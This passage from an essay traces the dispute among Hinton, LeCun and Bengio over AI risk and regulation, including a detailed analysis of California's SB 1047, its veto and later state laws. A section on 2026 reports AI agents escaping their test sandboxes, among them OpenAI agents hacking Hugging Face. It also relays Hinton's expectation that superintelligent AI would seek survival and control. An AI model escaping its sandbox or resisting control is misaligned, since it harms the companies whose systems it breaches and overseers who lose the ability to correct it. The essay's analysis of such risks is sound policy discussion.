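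The analogy with nuclear weapons fails because they have almost no use besides destruction, whereas an AI model that helps an attacker also helps students, doctors and the people defending a network. LeCun preferred to compare AI with the printing press. In *Yann LeCun*, a TIME interview, he said that printing had also let people with bad intentions spread misinformation, but that its benefits were so overwhelming that society might want to live with the risks. He accepted that anyone who thinks the risk is existential would see this trade-off differently. Physical control also differs, since a government can guard enriched uranium, while someone who obtains a model that describes a pathogen still needs a laboratory to make the pathogen.

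Hinton's joke therefore counts against the argument that publishing is safe because good people outnumber bad ones. It doesn't show that developers should keep any particular model closed, because that depends on how much more damage one person could do with the model than without it, and how quickly others could respond. Bengio's comparison with pathogens and jets is a better guide to that decision, since both have legitimate uses and governments restrict them according to the danger. He had also said that current systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk, so he and LeCun may not have disagreed much about the models of 2023.

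LeCun and Bengio also agreed that secrecy has drawbacks. LeCun said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that concentrated power through proprietary AI was a much bigger danger than everything else, because a few companies would control what everyone reads and hears. Bengio called concentrated power "the number two problem", after existential risk, in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). He criticized LeCun for overconfidence, saying "he doesn't know — nobody knows."

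On November 1 LeCun wrote that governments could regulate products, and should do so when lives depended on them, as with driving assistance. He opposed regulating research and development, especially through "arbitrary limits on computation levels". Hinton had warned that companies were planning to train models with 100 times more computation within 18 months, and that nobody knew how powerful they would be. LeCun later posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption saying that people can disagree on important things "but still be good friends". The argument resumed on X in September 2024 over California's bill SB 1047.

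### How much weight to give a peer

In late November 2023 Hinton complained that LeCun gave far too little weight to the opinions of equally qualified experts. Philosophers call a dispute between people who are equally well informed and equally able to judge a peer disagreement. One common view is that each peer should move toward the other's opinion. For example, if two equally careful diners split a bill in their heads and get different answers, neither has more reason to think the other made the mistake.

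In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, thought Hinton was right about his former colleague LeCun, who didn't strike Marcus as a great listener. On substance, Marcus criticized both men. He judged that Hinton had only an intuition to support his belief that neural networks understand things, and that LeCun had only a hope that AI would turn out all right.

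LeCun could answer that the others are not his peers on this question, since skill at building neural networks may not carry over to predicting what machines will do to society. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum essay, raises this doubt when discussing a friend of the writer who had dismissed such warnings until Hinton endorsed them in May 2023. But this answer would take away LeCun's own authority too. Alternatively, he could argue that Hinton and Bengio's agreement is weaker evidence than two independent conclusions would be, because they talk to each other and rely on many of the same arguments.

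If he accepts the complaint anyway, he still has to decide how far to move his estimate. Two figures from Tegmark can illustrate the problem, though neither is LeCun's or Hinton's own. Tegmark put the risk of an asteroid strike at one in 100 million and the risk from AI at 10% or more.

Averaging the two probabilities gives about 5%. The alternative is to average the odds, that is, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds for 10% are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and for one in 100 million they are almost exactly 0.00000001. The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

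√(0.11 × 0.00000001) ≈ 0.000033, or about 1 in 30,000

Both methods give the two people equal weight, yet the answers differ by a factor of about 1,500. The larger number dominates a simple average, while a geometric mean treats each tenfold difference as an equal step. LeCun therefore couldn't settle on an estimate just by following the advice to "take your peers seriously". He would still have to move a long way, because even 1 in 30,000 is more than 3,000 times the estimate he would have started with. With eight billion people alive, that risk still implies an expected loss of more than 250,000 lives.

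Hinton has put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%, according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would be fatal. The page calls this his "independent" assessment, presumably meaning his estimate before he allows for anyone else's view. It attributes the split among experts to the field's immaturity and recommends reading the arguments on both sides. That's sensible, since averaging the estimates of people who disagree this much does little to show who is right.

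### Maternal instincts, and machines without goals

By August 2025 Hinton had his own proposal, which was for developers to give AI a "maternal instinct", Fortune reported. He expects a superintelligent system to want to survive and to gain more control, so he thinks plans that depend on people staying in charge will fail. He instead wants AI to look after people even though it would be far more capable than they are, as a mother looks after her baby.

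This is closer to LeCun's position than anything Hinton had said in 2023, because LeCun's design also relies on built-in motives. The important difference is obedience. LeCun wants a machine that can do nothing except pursue the goals people give it, while Hinton has given up on that and hopes for a machine that cares about people when they can no longer give it orders. Byrnes's question about how to program kindness applies to Hinton's artificial mother as much as to LeCun's robot.

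Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that his work at LawZero had made him "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. His proposed system, Scientist AI, would make honest predictions without pursuing aims of its own. LeCun criticized the proposal the next month, after Bengio described it at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. In a post reproduced on the blog page *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He repeated his view, which Bengio shares, that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe, but he blamed their lack of objectives, saying they only imitate the people who wrote their training text.

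LeCun's objection confuses two meanings of "objective", what a system is trained to optimize and what it tries to achieve once trained. Engineers train a weather model to make accurate forecasts, but the finished model doesn't try to change the weather. LeCun drew this distinction himself in 2019 as a reason not to worry, when he told Russell that nearly all AI systems were trained in advance to optimize an objective and then carried out the task without regard to that objective.

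A better objection would be that people will soon use a good predictor to choose actions. If somebody asks it which of a thousand plans would make the most money and then carries out the answer, the person and the predictor together behave much like the agent Bengio wants to avoid. Scientist AI is also still a research project, so Bengio's confidence is as premature as LeCun's.

### Escaped agents in 2026

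By then LeCun had left Meta. He was executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). Asked in Delhi whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he said "possibly not" in his lifetime. The company is building the kind of world models that his design requires. LeCun's views didn't change after he left Meta, which weakens the suspicion that he was only defending his employer, much as Hinton's unchanged views after his own departure weakened Ng's theory. But LeCun now has a commercial interest in persuading people that LLMs are a dead end. He expects the industry to recognize the shift away from LLMs by early 2027, according to PodRocket's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*.

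During 2026 several AI agents broke out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test them. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton and LeCun both commented, but not to each other. In August, Hinton shared a stage with Ng and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li at a Las Vegas conference. He called such cases "scary" and said that AIs were "doing things people did not intend them to do", according to *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026).

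Two months later, LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He called the sandboxes leaky and "horribly designed", and the incidents "totally preventable".

The two descriptions are compatible, because an agent can follow its instructions exactly and still do something nobody intended, as Russell's coffee robot does. LeCun may well be right that better sandboxes would have prevented these incidents. But in 2016 and 2019 he argued that a takeover was far-fetched because nobody would be foolish enough to build a powerful machine without safeguards. By his 2026 explanation, some of the best-funded laboratories in the world built inadequate ones. The incidents fall far short of extinction, and companies can learn from them, as he always said they would, but they are still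 evidence against relying on developers to be careful the first time.

LeCun has also changed his account of why AI executives give warnings. In 2023 he accused them of using fear to gain control over regulation. Now he called their talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, "deluded". Commercial strategy is a weaker explanation if the warnings hurt the companies that give them, and LeCun put more of the blame on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. He said "paranoia" led its followers inside the laboratories to make poor decisions. In his open letter that October, Bengio treated the same employees' fears as justified.

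## California's bill SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take safety measures. Hinton and Bengio supported it and LeCun opposed it. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### What the bill required

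The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its developer had used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it and that computation had cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further on additional data, also created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

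Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, including any that other people might add by modifying the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. The shutdown requirement covered training and copies under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

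The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". A critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that ordinary people could already find didn't count. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General.

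To hold a developer liable for a catastrophe, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had violated the law, for instance by failing to take reasonable care. Fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They were limited to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computation cost $100 million, the first fine could have been at most $10 million, which is small compared with $500 million in damage. But the Attorney General could also have sought damages, or asked a court to order a developer to comply before any harm occurred.

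### How the amendments changed it

An earlier version of the bill, analyzed by the Senate Judiciary Committee, had no cost test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well. Later changes added the $100 million test, which gave small companies more certainty, and removed the performance clause. As a result, the bill did not cover a model that matched the largest ones using less computation, at least until 2027, when a state agency could revise the computing threshold.

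In July the bill still required developers to certify their compliance to a new state division "under penalty of perjury", according to Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024). The final text had neither the perjury provision nor the division, though it created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations. It also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty to take reasonable care. A Brookings commentary argued that AI developers already owed reasonable care under tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, so the bill largely clarified an existing duty.

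Some amendments made the bill stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed outside audits starting in 2028, and the final text moved the start to 2026.

Lovely (2024) recounts in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Anthropic asked Wiener to drop most enforcement before harm occurred and instead make developers liable if poor safety plans contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener partly agreed, limiting the fines but keeping court orders. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

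### The case for the bill

On August 7, before the last of these changes, Bengio and Hinton wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, also signed. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". Under the bill, companies would not need a license or permission to train a model, and would assess their own risks.

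The four worried that people would misuse AI to attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and that companies were building agents that could take significant actions without human direction. They thought some of these dangers could emerge within years, but they said almost nothing about extinction. Someone who considered extinction far-fetched could therefore still support the bill, so a person's position on it was an imperfect guide to their view in the wider dispute.

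They argued that the bill would not drive companies away, because it applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. Few startups could spend $100 million on training a model, and the large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures voluntarily. In the letter they also mentioned aircraft, which LeCun had used at the Munk Debate as an example of successful engineering. They credited regulators as well as industry for safe flying, and blamed looser oversight for Boeing's failures.

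These are good reasons to expect modest costs, but the letter went too far in calling the opposing claim false. It argued that companies should not mind being accountable for risks if those risks were science fiction. But even a company certain that its model is harmless may have to pay for audits and lawyers, or delay a release because it doesn't know what a court will consider reasonable.

A week later, Bengio (2024) answered Fei-Fei Li in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. Li had written in Fortune that the bill would harm smaller developers and that its shutdown requirement would devastate open source. Bengio pointed out that the requirement covered only models under the developer's control, a limit that legislators had added for open-source developers. He also argued that legal duties would put competitors on an equal footing, because a careful company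 would no longer lose ground to one that broke its voluntary promises.

Bengio wrote that society can't let corporations "grade their own homework", but in the same article he praised a bill that relied on companies to assess themselves. The bill's outside audits reduced this tension, although the auditors would have checked compliance with the law, not decided independently whether a model was safe to release.

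Bengio said he had always supported open source but didn't think it was good in all circumstances. He gave the example of an open-weight model that its developer could no longer recall, which people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The bill would almost certainly not have covered that model, since image generators of the time cost far less than $100 million to train. Bengio accepted that compliance would take serious work for much more advanced open models.

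### LeCun's objections, and the case of Llama 3.1

LeCun had told AFP in 2021 that he generally preferred regulating particular applications of AI to regulating the technology itself (The Star, *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*, 2021). SB 1047 regulated the technology, with duties that began before training, when a developer might not know what people would use the model for.

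LeCun's principle of regulating uses works well for products like driving assistance, which companies sell for a known purpose and regulators can test. It works less well against someone who uses a general model to plan an attack, because the attack is already illegal and the attacker won't apply for approval. It also does little about an agent that escapes during testing, before anyone has put it to use. The principle suits most of AI's ordinary risks, but it leaves out many of the cases that the bill was written for.

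LeCun's other main objection was that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI", as he wrote in a July 12 post praising Andrew Ng's argument against it. Hetzner (2024) reproduced the post in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*. In another post, quoted by Lovely, LeCun predicted that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." He reasoned that startups and academic researchers depend on large open-weight models, which somebody else has paid to train and then published.

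Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model Meta had published by mid-2024, provides a test of this prediction. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it had trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was about:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

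The computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B was 38% of SB 1047's computing threshold. Whether the training exceeded the cost threshold depends on the price of processor time. Meta's model card lists about 31 million hours, which would cost $93 million at $3 an hour and $123 million at $4. SB 1047 would not have covered the model at either price, because a model had to exceed both thresholds.

The bill generally would not have covered modified copies of Llama 3.1 405B either, because its rules for copies and fine-tuned versions applied only when the original was a covered model. Startups could have kept adapting the model outside the bill unless they trained it so much further that the result crossed the main thresholds.

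If Meta had published a successor above both thresholds, it would not have had to shut down other people's copies, but before release it would have had to consider what those people might do with them. Another company that then fine-tuned the successor with 4 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $40 million would have become the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties.

The bill was less clear about cheap fine-tuning, which is probably how someone would remove a model's safeguards. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the bill also counted unmodified copies. Meta would still have had to test for the risks of later modifications, but a court might have had to decide whether its other duties extended to a copy that someone had altered for $1,000.

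LeCun was therefore wrong about the open models that existed when he wrote, but his concern about future ones was reasonable. A cautious company might stop publishing its largest models if it could be liable for what strangers did with them. Bengio would probably accept that result for a dangerous model. LeCun expected companies to hold back harmless models too, which is more likely under a vaguely worded law.

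Meta, Google and OpenAI also opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist, which is a reason to check his claims but isn't evidence that he was insincere. Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office, also an interested party, had facilitated Bengio's article.

### The exchange of September 2024

On September 9, after the bill passed, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement urging Newsom to sign it. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Hinton signed the statement, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*.

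Two days later, LeCun wrote on X that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed inexperience, naïveté about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". VentureBeat presented this as a direct response to Hinton's endorsement, but the description fits young employees much better than Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades and no longer worked for a company developing AI.

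LeCun's suspicion of the employees was reasonable, because people who join an AI company are more likely than others to believe in its prospects. But these employees had seen unreleased models, and many were supporting a law that their own companies opposed. Events since then have partly supported them on timing. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which showed that agents could break into a real company's systems, though the attack was not on critical infrastructure.

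### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, so that strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

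One of Newsom's first two objections implies that the bill covered too little and the other that it covered too much, but both follow from the bill's use of size as a stand-in for danger. His emphasis on how people use AI was close to LeCun's position, but he rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom then chose Li, whose criticism Bengio had tried to answer, to lead a group of researchers working on new proposals.

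The bill partly met his demand for adaptability, because the state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost test, which would have risen only with inflation, so cheaper models would have stayed outside the law however dangerous they became.

### Later laws and the computing threshold

Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as much narrower than SB 1047. SB 53 kept the whistleblower protections and the requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, though developers now have 15 days to file most reports. It dropped the shutdown duty, the annual outside audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 mainly requires developers to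 disclose how they manage risk, while SB 1047 would also have let a court decide whether they had managed it well enough.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so.

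Hinton and Bengio supported the RAISE Act when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, according to TechCrunch. Governor Kathy Hochul later signed it on the condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, so the version they supported was stronger. LeCun's principle would count against all three laws, since they regulate model developers rather than particular uses. But his prediction about open source applies much less to a law that mostly requires disclosure.

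SB 53 still uses 10^26 operations to define the models it covers, but that threshold has become much less useful. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. SB 1047 would not have covered those models in 2026 either, even though they were far more capable than any its drafters had seen.

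This supports Newsom's objection and LeCun's earlier complaint about computing limits, but not the conclusion that the models need no oversight. A computing threshold is useful because a developer can estimate how much computing a model will need before training starts, whereas nobody can measure the model's abilities until it exists. Legislators could keep the threshold as an early warning and add a test of what the finished model can do. The performance clause that Wiener removed from SB 1047 was a rough attempt at this.
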